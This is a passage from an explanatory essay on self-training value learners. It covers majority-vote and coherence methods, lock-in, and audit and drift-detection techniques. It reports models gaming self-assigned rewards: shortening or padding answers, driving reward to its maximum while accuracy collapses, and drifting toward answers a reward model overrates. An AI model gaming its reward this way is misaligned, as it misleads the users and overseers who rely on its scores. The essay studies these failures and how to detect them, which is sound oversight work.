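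This window closes quickly. Once the misreading makes up 96% of attempts, a batch of eight has only a 27% chance of containing the rival answer at all. After three more rounds the chance is below 2%, and the rival answer cannot win a vote if it never appears. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier repairs for treating wrong majorities as a fixed property of the labels, when they develop during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of false majorities rises sharply with the difficulty of the questions, so they are most common where help would be most useful.

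### What happened in training

He and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics problems, where they could compare the model's votes with the true answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers across three sets of competition problems. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

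Better settings delayed this collapse but didn't prevent it. The team tested five ways for a model to score itself, varying the batch size, the number of votes, the randomness of the answers and the strength of the penalty. Models eventually got worse under nearly every combination. The most stable long run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Two of the five scoring methods closely resemble the reward that Fu and colleagues analysed, and both failed. One rewards the probability of the whole answer. Every extra word multiplies that probability by a number below one, so the model learned to give very short answers. An assistant with this reward would drift towards brevity whatever its user wanted, and a builder could easily mistake that for something the assistant had learned about the user. The other method rewards the average log-probability of the words in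 the answer, which removes the advantage of brevity, but the model padded its answers with repetitive text because repeated words are easy to predict.

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues also trained the model on one problem at a time. They used the averaged log-probability reward and made 100 passes over each of 25 problems. On 22 of the problems, the model only grew more certain of its initial answer. On the other three, training changed whether the model's top answer was correct, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's top answer was not. Self-training can therefore correct an error on a problem, but only if the scoring method already tends to favor the right answer.

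More training data also made collapse more likely. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for all 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions with different random seeds. According to He and colleagues, this may be because a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else, whereas thousands of problems force a general change in how it answers. After 600 steps, the run with 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the run with 32.

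Training can be stable without correcting the model's errors. In one experiment, the team chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, and the votes were moving towards unanimity. Even so, the model's scores on two separate sets of competition problems went up. Similarly, when the team trained the model on single problems where its highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

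This finding is encouraging for training a model in mathematics but worrying for value learning. If the 32 problems had been 32 things one user cared about, the learner would have been certain and wrong about all of them, while its improving scores on other tests made training appear to be going well. Collapse can be a warning sign, but lock-in can also happen without it.

### Why wrong labels can still teach something useful

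A model can improve even when it trains on wrong answers, partly because a wrong majority still penalises many other errors, as *CoRE* (2026) points out. Suppose a model attempts a sum ten times. Four attempts give 12, one gives the correct answer of 15, and the other five give five different wrong answers. A majority vote mistakenly rewards 12 and penalises 15, but it rightly penalises the other five.

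This benefit disappears when there are only two answers. If a model judges which of two responses a user would prefer and the majority picks the wrong one, every dissenting vote is right, so training penalises only correct judgments. Value learners often learn from this kind of comparison.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers a more general explanation. It compares each majority-vote update with the one that the true labels would have produced. Wrong votes can shrink the update or change its direction. Wilson and colleagues show that the change in direction vanishes in large batches if the errors on different prompts are unrelated, however many labels are wrong.

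Training on majority votes can improve a model even when most of the votes are wrong, as long as the errors are unrelated. Suppose the vote is wrong on 60 of the 100 prompts in a batch. Each right label pushes the model one unit in the correct direction, and each wrong label pushes it one unit in some unrelated direction. Unrelated pushes mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. The batch therefore moves the model 40 units the right way and about 8 units off course. With 10,000 prompts and the same error rate, the model moves 4,000 units the right way and about 77 off course.

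Now suppose that all 60 wrong labels favour the shorter answer. The batch still moves the model 40 units the right way, but also 60 units towards brevity. A larger batch doesn't change that ratio, so this protection fails when the wrong labels come from a misreading.

Wilson and colleagues found that, on five models, majority-vote errors were as unrelated across prompts as random rewards would be. Majority-vote updates agreed with true-label updates as closely as two independent true-label updates agreed with each other. This held at every point in training that they examined, but only for the next step. Models trained on true labels still performed better by the end of full runs.

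Later work still finds both outcomes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small mathematics model kept its initially correct solutions to some problems and solved new ones. On other problems, it lost solutions that its initial votes had supported, which the paper attributes to repeated training on wrong majorities.

All of these experiments use mathematics, and only some of the lessons carry over to values. The recursion carries over because it doesn't depend on what the answers mean. The specific limits, such as 128 problems or 1,000 steps, apply to one small model and one collection of problems. The benefit of training on wrong answers probably carries over least, because mistaken judgments about one user often share a cause, while arithmetic slips on unrelated problems have little in common.

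### The case for coherence

Some self-training methods look at how a model's answers fit together, and these have the best results on human judgments. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed one called internal coherence maximization. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant, and searches for a set of labels with a high score:

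score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For example, a label that ranks honesty as more harmless than lying makes it easier to predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Contradictions are simple logical clashes, such as labelling response A better than B and also B better than A. α sets the balance between these two parts of the score. Without the part that covers contradictions, the search could get a high score by giving every case the same label.

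The search begins with about eight random labels and then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a case, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that best fits the others.
2. It repairs any contradictions that this creates.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and does so more strictly as the search goes on.

The pretrained model then trains on the resulting labels. The table compares its accuracy on new cases with that of the same model trained on external labels.

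| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether answers are true | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Judging whether mathematical solutions are correct | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Judging which response is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label per case) |

The last row matters most for value learning. A model with no human labels for the task agreed with the majority of four human judges more often than a model that had learned from individual human labels. Wen and colleagues then used a scaled-up version of the method to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

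The method's accuracy on one test fell only moderately when the researchers made all eight initial labels wrong, because the search later corrected them. This is the opposite of lock-in, but it is a drawback when the goal is to learn about an individual. If a user had unusual tastes, the search could probably also change eight correct labels to wrong ones.

When Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the method's published code on the helpfulness task for *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 cases. They would have needed true labels to know when to stop, and the method is meant for situations without them. Much simpler techniques came close to the published results, including plain bootstrapping, where the model's predictions from one round serve as examples in the next.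 These techniques gained little from larger training sets and sometimes collapsed to around 50–55% accuracy, while accuracy kept improving when the model trained on true labels. Labelling the data once and keeping the labels fixed avoided the collapse.

### Why coherence can help

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of these methods. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a prior, usually a pretrained model. This equals the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. A coherent set can also be described in few bits using the prior, just as a compression program needs less space for text with regular patterns.

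One of the paper's examples shows how choosing the most coherent set of answers differs from answering each question separately. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with the four combinations equally common. Mustard is then more likely than mayonnaise on a burger, at 35% compared with 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But each of the four other combinations has a probability of only 17.5%, so the most coherent guess about a stranger is mayonnaise on both. That guess is the most likely to be right about both foods, though mustard is a better guess for the burger alone.

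Searching for a coherent set of answers can correct errors that would survive if the model considered each question alone. If a wrong answer fits badly with the model's answers to fifty related questions, the search will tend to change it. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model is an exact instance of this search, and that simple bootstrapping approximates it under some conditions. Internal coherence maximization optimizes a close variant in which every answer has to fit all the others, rather than only the earlier ones.

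Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, with a penalty on answers that take many bits to describe. It gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, and this limit is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. A pretrained language model is a natural choice of prior because it has learned from so much text. Qiu and colleagues note that the best lower limit does not make a method the best in practice, and they have not compared their penalty with other kinds.

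In a small experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics questions in light of its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, and its accuracy on new questions rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds, and the paper recommends stopping early because too much optimization can produce unnatural text.

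### A coherent picture of the wrong person

A search for coherence finds a pattern the model already knows well, which may not be the one the person has in mind. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary reader who likes any poem that mentions the sun. The model had to judge which poem in each pair was better, when only one contained the word "sun". Its accuracy was no better than chance, because its general idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. An individual user's preferences are often like this. They may be simple and consistent but still not what a model would guess from everything it has read.

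Self-training can do worse when another pattern in the data stands out more than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested bootstrapping and several related methods on data with a distracting feature. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect, and a change of tense had almost none. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. With one exception, the labels they produced matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth, even though the prompt asked about truth.

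Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with statements of political values, such as typical liberal or conservative claims. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and hesitant about the politics, so nearly all of the variation in its scores should come from the mathematics. For every method without true labels for the task, less than 60% of the variation did, so the methods were almost as confident about contested values as about mathematics. Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods where they have no labels to check against.

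Coherence can also erase real differences between situations. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, revising each answer in light of the others over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and one about photosynthesis came to include the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers describe this set-up as lightly cherry-picked, and two others showed the same tendency less consistently. Still, the result suggests that a search for coherence could lead to a single style for a user who wants warmth at home and plain facts at work, because one style is easier to predict than two.

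Qiu and colleagues present coherence optimization as a formal model of reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning that John Rawls made famous and philosophers have long debated. In reflective equilibrium, a person compares their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revises either until they fit. Their example is slavery, which people came to recognise as wrong partly because it contradicted the principle that everyone has innate rights.

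Reflective equilibrium is a helpful comparison, but it requires people to examine their own judgments and decide which to give up. A learner that searches for coherence without consulting the user instead revises its guesses about the user's judgments, and it can settle on a stable set of guesses that the user would immediately reject.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on a view that is coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that what the model learned in pretraining rules out most such views, and that mistaken ideologies have historically failed when new observations contradicted them. They leave open whether these influences are enough to single out one equilibrium. The reply is also weaker for a learner that is already locked in, because it no longer receives the observations that would contradict its misreading.

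### The condition that reconciles the results

Qiu and colleagues' guarantee applies only if, under the prior, the complete set of true answers takes fewer bits to describe than the average set of answers the prior would produce. The true answers must be likely enough as a set, even if they aren't the most likely answers to the individual questions. Otherwise, the search may converge on a set of answers that is coherent but false. He and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that sharpening helps when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and does harm when it doesn't.

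Which of these two outcomes occurs depends on whether the model's errors are related. If each of its judgments about one preference is right 55% of the time and the errors are unrelated, the majority of 1,001 judgments is right 99.9% of the time. Training a single model on many cases pools its judgments in roughly this way, so self-training can turn many weak hints into a reliable conclusion. If every judgment rests on the same guess about the user, as with the annotators who always chose the longer answer, pooling them doesn't improve accuracy, but sharpening makes the model nearly certain in either case.

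To tell whether self-training is making the learner more accurate or only more confident, the builder needs some labels from outside the training loop, and should check what the errors have in common as well as how many there are. Twenty errors scattered over tone, length and format are much less dangerous than twenty that all favour brevity.

The condition is most likely to hold for preferences that people widely share, because a model's pretraining text covers at length what people in general find helpful, honest or cruel. This probably explains why Wen and colleagues' assistant did so well without human labels. The text includes very little about how one particular user differs from everyone else. If most people like short emails and this user wants detail, the prior favours the wrong account from the start, and self-training will make the assistant more certain of it.

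## Checking a running learner for lock-in and drift

Most of the numbers a training run produces without human help look equally good whether or not the learner has misread its user. As earlier sections explained, the learner's confidence, its agreement with itself and the likelihood can all rise while the learner settles on a wrong reading.

Self-assigned reward is also an unreliable check. In an extreme test by He and colleagues, a model attempted 1,024 problems, set its own rewards by majority vote, and then went through 1,024 updates with those same rewards. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

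The same team based an indicator, the Model Collapse Step, on this kind of failure. The builder trains a model on its own majority votes and counts the steps until reward accuracy, the share of attempts that receive the correct reward, falls below 1%. The seven models tested collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, and those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. Measuring the collapse took less than a fifth as much computation as that full training.

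Measuring the indicator requires true answers, because He and colleagues calculate reward accuracy by comparing each self-assigned reward with the one the true answer would have earned. They present the indicator as needing no true answers, but that holds only for the training. The indicator estimates how well a base model's confidence matches correctness on a type of problem, which helps a builder choose a model to start from but doesn't measure lock-in. Reward accuracy falls below 1% only when a model is wrong about nearly everything, so a learner that has misread one user's taste for detail would never trigger the indicator.

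### Restarting from other seeds

In a restart test, the builder trains several copies of the learner from different starting points and compares their final answers to a fixed set of questions about the user. The replay-order test described earlier instead keeps the starting point the same and shuffles the evidence. A restart test takes computing time but needs no new human labels.

Ordinary restarts change the random seed or draw a different sample of seed labels. Reversed restarts give the copies the opposite of a belief the builder suspects is wrong. For the busy-week assistant, the builder would flip every seed label about length, so the copies start out assuming the user wants detail. If the later evidence is strong enough to settle the question, the original and reversed copies should end up with the same belief. If each keeps the belief it started with, that starting belief determined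 the outcome.

Reversed restarts are much better than ordinary restarts at exposing lock-in. Rabin and Schrag's biased learner settled on the wrong reading in 19% of runs. Five ordinary restarts, each with its own stream of evidence, would all reach the right reading 34% of the time, and the test would then miss the problem. A reversed restart begins one step on the wrong side and stays wrong 57% of the time, so five of them would all recover in only 1.5% of tests.

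When the copies disagree, the builder can tell what to ask the user, but not which copy is right. One or two questions about length may be enough to settle it.

### Why agreement between copies proves little

Copies of a learner may agree because they share a pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same human preferences, yet one ranked "Freedom" highest and the other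 "Love".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed at first, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 comparisons closed most of it, but a gap remained between these models and ones built on Alibaba's Qwen. A learner with 25 comparisons from one user has far less evidence to override what it inherits from its base model. Ten training runs that start from Gemma could all agree about that user because they share a base model.

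Even models with the same design and the same source of pretraining text can differ in this way. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. The researchers then selected the response that each reward model scored highest in a batch. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored that response much higher than those from other runs did. When two reward models from different runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Combining models from different runs helped more than combining models from one run, but all the models shared some errors.

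At least one restart should therefore use a base model from another family. The builder should also avoid grading a base model's outputs with a reward model built on that same base model, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour such outputs, whatever preference data they trained on.

Some researchers go further and estimate accuracy from agreement alone, which can work well. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compared four models, each in two modes, on the kind of chart opticians use. Their rates of agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with their accuracy. But the models shared a tendency to answer "right". On a chart where every symbol pointed right, this bias alone would have made them agree on the correct answer, while on a chart where every symbol pointed left, it would have made them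 agree on the wrong one.

Without labels, such methods can also get the direction backwards, as in the mirror-image readings of reading times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated a judge that was worse than chance at recognising members of a category. The true share of members was 30%, but the method without labels estimated about 60%. Given a random member and a random non-member, it ranked the member higher only 27% of the time. Labelling a tenth of the items raised that to 72% and removed nearly all the error in the estimated share.

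### Comparing the learner with an audit set

An audit set is a collection of human-labelled cases that the builder keeps out of training. After each round, the builder records how often the learner agrees with these labels and how confident it is on the same cases.

| State of the learner | Agreement with the audit set | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning well | Rises, then levels off near the limit set by people's own inconsistency | Rises to about the same level |
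| Locked in | Stays below that limit | Rises or stays high |
| Drifting | Falls | Often rises |

The number of labels depends on how small a change the builder wants to catch. Suppose the learner has been 85% accurate and the builder wants to notice a fall to 80%. The builder accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / 0.05]² ≈ 340

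The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.84 comes from the 80% detection rate, and the square roots measure how much each accuracy varies by chance. The formula assumes the builder already knows the 85% precisely. Estimating it from a separate batch of the same size would raise the requirement to about 710 labels per batch.

Scoring the same cases every round takes fewer cases, because the builder only has to count those whose result changes. If 7% go from right to wrong and 2% go the other way, about 220 cases are enough to detect the decline. But if the builder adjusts the learner until it does well on these cases, they will stop representing the user's other preferences.

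Few users would label even 220 cases. A builder can pool ten labels from each of 34 users, but the pooled labels show only whether the learner is getting worse on average. The learner could badly misread two of those users without changing the average much.

The same problem arises within one user's preferences. A misreading confined to 4% of cases can lower average accuracy by at most four points. If accuracy on those cases falls from 85% to 50%, the average drops by only 1.4 points, and a random audit would need about 4,100 labels to detect the change reliably.

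Ten labels from the affected cases would do the same job. The builder raises an alarm if the learner gets six or fewer right, which happens 5% of the time at 85% accuracy and 83% of the time at 50%. The builder should therefore stratify an audit by dividing cases into groups and sampling enough from each.

It is useful to group cases by preference, such as length or tone, and by situation, such as busy or quiet weeks. Cases on which the learner is very confident should have their own group, because a misreading passes a confidence threshold more easily than scattered mistakes do. But more groups mean more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the builder should expect one false alarm per round.

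### Auditing what the learner produces now

An audit set that was representative in January may miss the learner's errors in June, because the learner now produces different answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this change in answers also matters for training. If a reward model is too simple to capture people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old answers differs from the version that best fits the new ones, even with unlimited labels on the old answers.

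Labels from other sources are a poor substitute for labels from the data a detector will be used on. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested detectors for cases in which two models agree on a wrong answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one type of detector scored 0.82 with labels from the target data and 0.64 with labels from other datasets. With another type, a method that used no labels scored 0.77, beating both labelled versions.

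*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a small model throughout training by recording whether each of its 25,600 answers was correct. Over all 100 steps, the average reward stayed four to six points below the model's true accuracy. If the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward, the reward would have risen above accuracy. The experiment had an answer key, but a builder modelling a person would have to ask for labels on a sample of recent answers.

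Many developers respond to this problem by collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a much larger reward model in place of people. In each round, this larger model labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The gap between the learned reward and the simulated human judgment narrowed each round, but it narrowed less after the third, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

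In these experiments, the best results came from keeping all earlier comparisons and restarting the answering model from its original state each round. Models that continued from a predecessor that had exploited the reward often failed to recover, even with the improved reward model. Wolf and colleagues also found that average scores hid differences among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. An audit should therefore include extra cases from the top of the learner's own ranking.

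*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that new labels can be accurate and still fail to correct the learner. In the paper's simulation, each answer was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and one point had the highest true value. A small reward model learned from the answering model's 50 most recent answers, all with correct scores, so the answering model's own choices determined which answers received labels. The answering model first moved towards the best point, then drifted away because it kept finding answers that the reward model overrated. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values.

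Their analysis also suggests a cheap check. Let r be the reward model's score for an answer and U the true value. One small training step on that answer changes its score by approximately

−η × (r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where η is the size of the step and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the model's parameters. The last factor is never negative, so training lowers the score if the answer was overrated and raises it if it was underrated. A builder can record how the scores of last round's favourite answers change after retraining. If they fall every round, the learner keeps finding answers that it overrates. This works only when the new labels come from people. With pseudo-labels, U is the learner's own opinion, and the change shows nothing about the user.

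### Testing a suspected misreading with matched pairs

An ordinary audit may show that the learner is wrong about some cases but not why. If the learner favours short answers, for example, those answers may also have been clearer. A counterfactual pair isolates the suspected cause with two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test four reward models and three language models that act as judges. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each answer, a language model first wrote a version with more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions and left out the original. Because the model had written both, its style was less likely to affect the comparison.

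They made pairs for 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. They measured skew, which is how often a model favours the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority.

The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 48% and 21%. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. But a strong skew can match people's preferences. The reward models favoured lists 89.5% of the time, but people favoured them too, and lists had the lowest rate of conflict.

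Disagreement among the annotators accounts for some of the conflict. After the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits, individual votes matched the majority 72% of the time for length and 86% for vagueness. For length, all three annotators agreed on only 14 of the 89 remaining pairs. A model that perfectly imitated one annotator would still often conflict with the majority.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the worse answer had more of the unwanted feature. Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon. Conflict rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued before, but with only 100 pairs per feature, increases of that size could be due to chance. A builder should compare the learner with people before correcting it, because people may like a feature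 that looks suspicious.

To apply this to the busy-week assistant, the builder would create short and long versions of the same answers, check which the learner scores higher, and ask the user to choose between them. The long versions must add detail, because a user who wants detail could reasonably reject padding like that in Bharadwaj and colleagues' long versions. It would also help to include both hurried and unhurried tasks, since the assistant mistook the user's hurry for a preference.

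### Asking the same person again

When a learner's agreement with old labels falls, the learner may have drifted or the person may have changed. The old labels alone can't show which happened, but the builder can find out by asking the same person the same questions again. This comparison requires the person's answers and the learner's predictions from both the original round and the new one.

| User's answers, then and now | Learner's predictions, then and now | Likely explanation |
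|---|---|---|
| Detail, detail | Detail, brevity | The learner drifted |
| Detail, brevity | Detail, detail | The user changed and the learner did not follow |
| Detail, brevity | Detail, brevity | The user changed and the learner followed |
| Detail, detail | Brevity, brevity | The learner misread the user and may be locked in |

An audit based only on the original answers would get the middle two rows wrong, approving the outdated learner and reporting drift in the one that had kept up. It would get the other two rows right, but the builder could not be sure of that without asking again.

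People also contradict themselves when their preferences haven't changed. If each answer reflects a stable preference 90% of the time, two answers to the same question will match only 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The builder can estimate this rate by repeating some questions after a few days. If answers to questions repeated after six months match about as often, there is little sign that the person has changed. Detecting a fall from 82% to 70% takes about 70 repeated questions, which is a lot to ask of one user. Even if the person has changed, months with the assistant may have shaped the new answers.

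Engineers face a similar problem when one language model judges another's work, because a change in scores could come from either model. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two by having the judge regularly score a fixed set of items, so any change in those scores must come from the judge. A builder can likewise give a value learner the same questions every week and go back to the user only when the learner's answers change. This catches drift but not lock-in, because a learner that has locked in a misreading keeps giving the same answers.

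### Checking often without constant false alarms

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, a builder who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data after each of 20 rounds has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, a common test that compares recent scores with earlier ones raised false alarms in 75% of drift-free runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

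Anytime-valid tests solve this problem by working like a bet. The builder starts with a pot of 1 and bets, one audited case at a time, against the claim that the learner is still at least 85% accurate. Each wrong answer multiplies the pot by 0.20/0.15, or 1.33, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. If accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the chance that the pot ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

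The builder can therefore check the pot after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the learner runs. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the pot takes about 330 cases on average to reach 20, close to the 340 for the single test. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, it takes about 70. Statisticians call this kind of pot an e-process, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that e-processes remain valid no matter when or why the observer stops.

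*Who Drifted* uses a test of this kind. The test raised false alarms in about 3% of runs without drift, and detected each of three kinds of drift in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% to 100% on the other. A more conventional test also kept false alarms low, but caught a subtle shift towards lenient scoring in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

Betting detects drift slowly if the learner has done well for a long time first. After 500 cases at 85% accuracy, the pot has typically shrunk to about 0.015, and it recovers only after many more errors. The builder can reduce this delay by dividing the initial pot among several bets that start on different dates, which keeps the guarantee.

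The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data can violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed data from real forecasting systems through detectors designed for continuous monitoring, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. For a value learner, the most likely violation is counting related cases as separate ones. Ten complaints from one bad afternoon are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so the builder should group cases by session. The builder should also test the monitor on a period when the learner was known to be working well.

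In the forecasting study, the system's automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. A value learner that retrains itself after every alarm could similarly discard a correct picture of its user because of a few unusual days. It is safer if an alarm prompts a few repeated questions to the user, and the builder changes the learner only if the answers confirm the problem.

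## Choosing outside evidence and deciding how much is needed

Asking the user again can expose a misreading because the user's answers do not depend on what the learner believes. Evidence with this property is an anchor. To test for it, a builder can ask whether the evidence would have been the same if the learner had held the opposite belief about the same user.

A user's silence after a short answer fails this test because, if the busy-week assistant had believed that the user wanted detail, the user would have reacted to a long answer instead. A user's choice between a short and a long version passes if the two are shown in random order. But the choice stops being an anchor if the assistant interprets it using its own note about brevity, so a fixed rule should record it.

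An anchor can still be wrong. The first week's emails misled the assistant even though they came before it had any belief about the user. The real comparisons that PerSPL uses for calibration could do the same. For an anchor to be useful, its errors must also have a different cause from the misreading.

### Where anchors come from

| Evidence | What it is good for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
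| Fresh human labels | Finding errors nobody suspected | The learner chooses the cases, or the raters share its misreading |
| Direct questions | Settling a suspected misreading quickly | The wording suggests an answer |
| Later regret or endorsement | Separating wants from haste and habit | It comes late, and only for outcomes the user noticed |
| Tasks with known preferences | Learning how a person's behaviour relates to their wants | Someone has to supply the known preferences |
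| A second learner | Pointing out cases to ask about | It shares data or a base model with the first |
| A mechanical checker | Unlimited, consistent checking | It covers only what a rule can state |

Direct questions give the most information for the effort once the builder knows what to ask. "Do you want the reasons for a recommendation, or just the recommendation?" takes a few seconds to answer. "Shall I keep it short, as usual?" is worse because it encourages people to say yes. When nobody knows what the learner has got wrong, fresh labels on varied cases are better, since they can reveal a problem no one thought to ask about.

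Later judgments help most with misreadings that come from people's behaviour. The man who scrolls until one in the morning seems at midnight to want to keep going, but at breakfast he may wish he had stopped. The busy-week user could look back at Monday's two-line summary on a quiet Friday and say whether it was enough. But later judgments can't show that people regret missing something if they never found out about it.

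The learner can work out how to read a person from tasks where it already knows their preferences, as in Shah and colleagues' simulations. A real user might state a budget and a deadline before booking a trip. The assistant would then know what this user wants and could see how they behave in a hurry.

Whichever anchors the builder chooses, some human attention has to be saved for the audit set.

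### How many direct answers a biased reader needs

The random-walk model of a biased reader gives a first estimate of the dose. Ordinary signals are right 70% of the time, and the learner misreads half of those that contradict its current belief. Now replace a share *a* of the signals with direct answers that are right 95% of the time and that the learner records correctly. When the learner favours the wrong belief, its lead moves towards the truth with probability

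0.35 × (1 − a) + 0.95 × a = 0.35 + 0.6a

This exceeds one half when *a* is more than 25%. Above that share, the learner always recovers eventually.

The calculation counts every signal equally, which wastes the better evidence. Bayes' rule weights a signal by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the signal is if the belief it supports is true. The weight is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for an ordinary signal and ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for a direct answer. While the learner is wrong, an ordinary signal moves it away from the truth by (0.65 − 0.35) × 0.85, or 0.25, on average. A direct answer moves it towards the truth by (0.95 − 0.05) × 2.94, or 2.65. The two balance when

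2.65a = 0.25 × (1 − a)

so about 9% of signals is enough. The required share rises with the misreading rate:

| Contrary signals misread | Direct answers needed, counted equally | Direct answers needed, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 75% | 42% | 17% |
| 100% | 53% | 24% |

All of this depends on the learner recording the answers correctly. Even a highly reliable source does not help much if the learner interprets its answers using the belief they are meant to correct. If the learner misread half of the contrary direct answers too, its lead would move towards the truth with probability 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, even if every signal were a direct answer. A learner with a lead of 20 in the wrong direction would then have about a 14% chance of ever returning to even.

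Timing also affects how many direct answers the learner needs. In this example, the same learner starts 20 signals on the wrong side and counts all signals equally. If 30% of signals are direct answers, it needs about 333 signals to return to even, including 100 direct answers. At 50%, it needs 67 signals, including 33 direct answers. If the builder asks only direct questions until the learner recovers, about 22 are enough, because no misread signals set it back in between. With proper weighting, six correct answers in a row would be enough.

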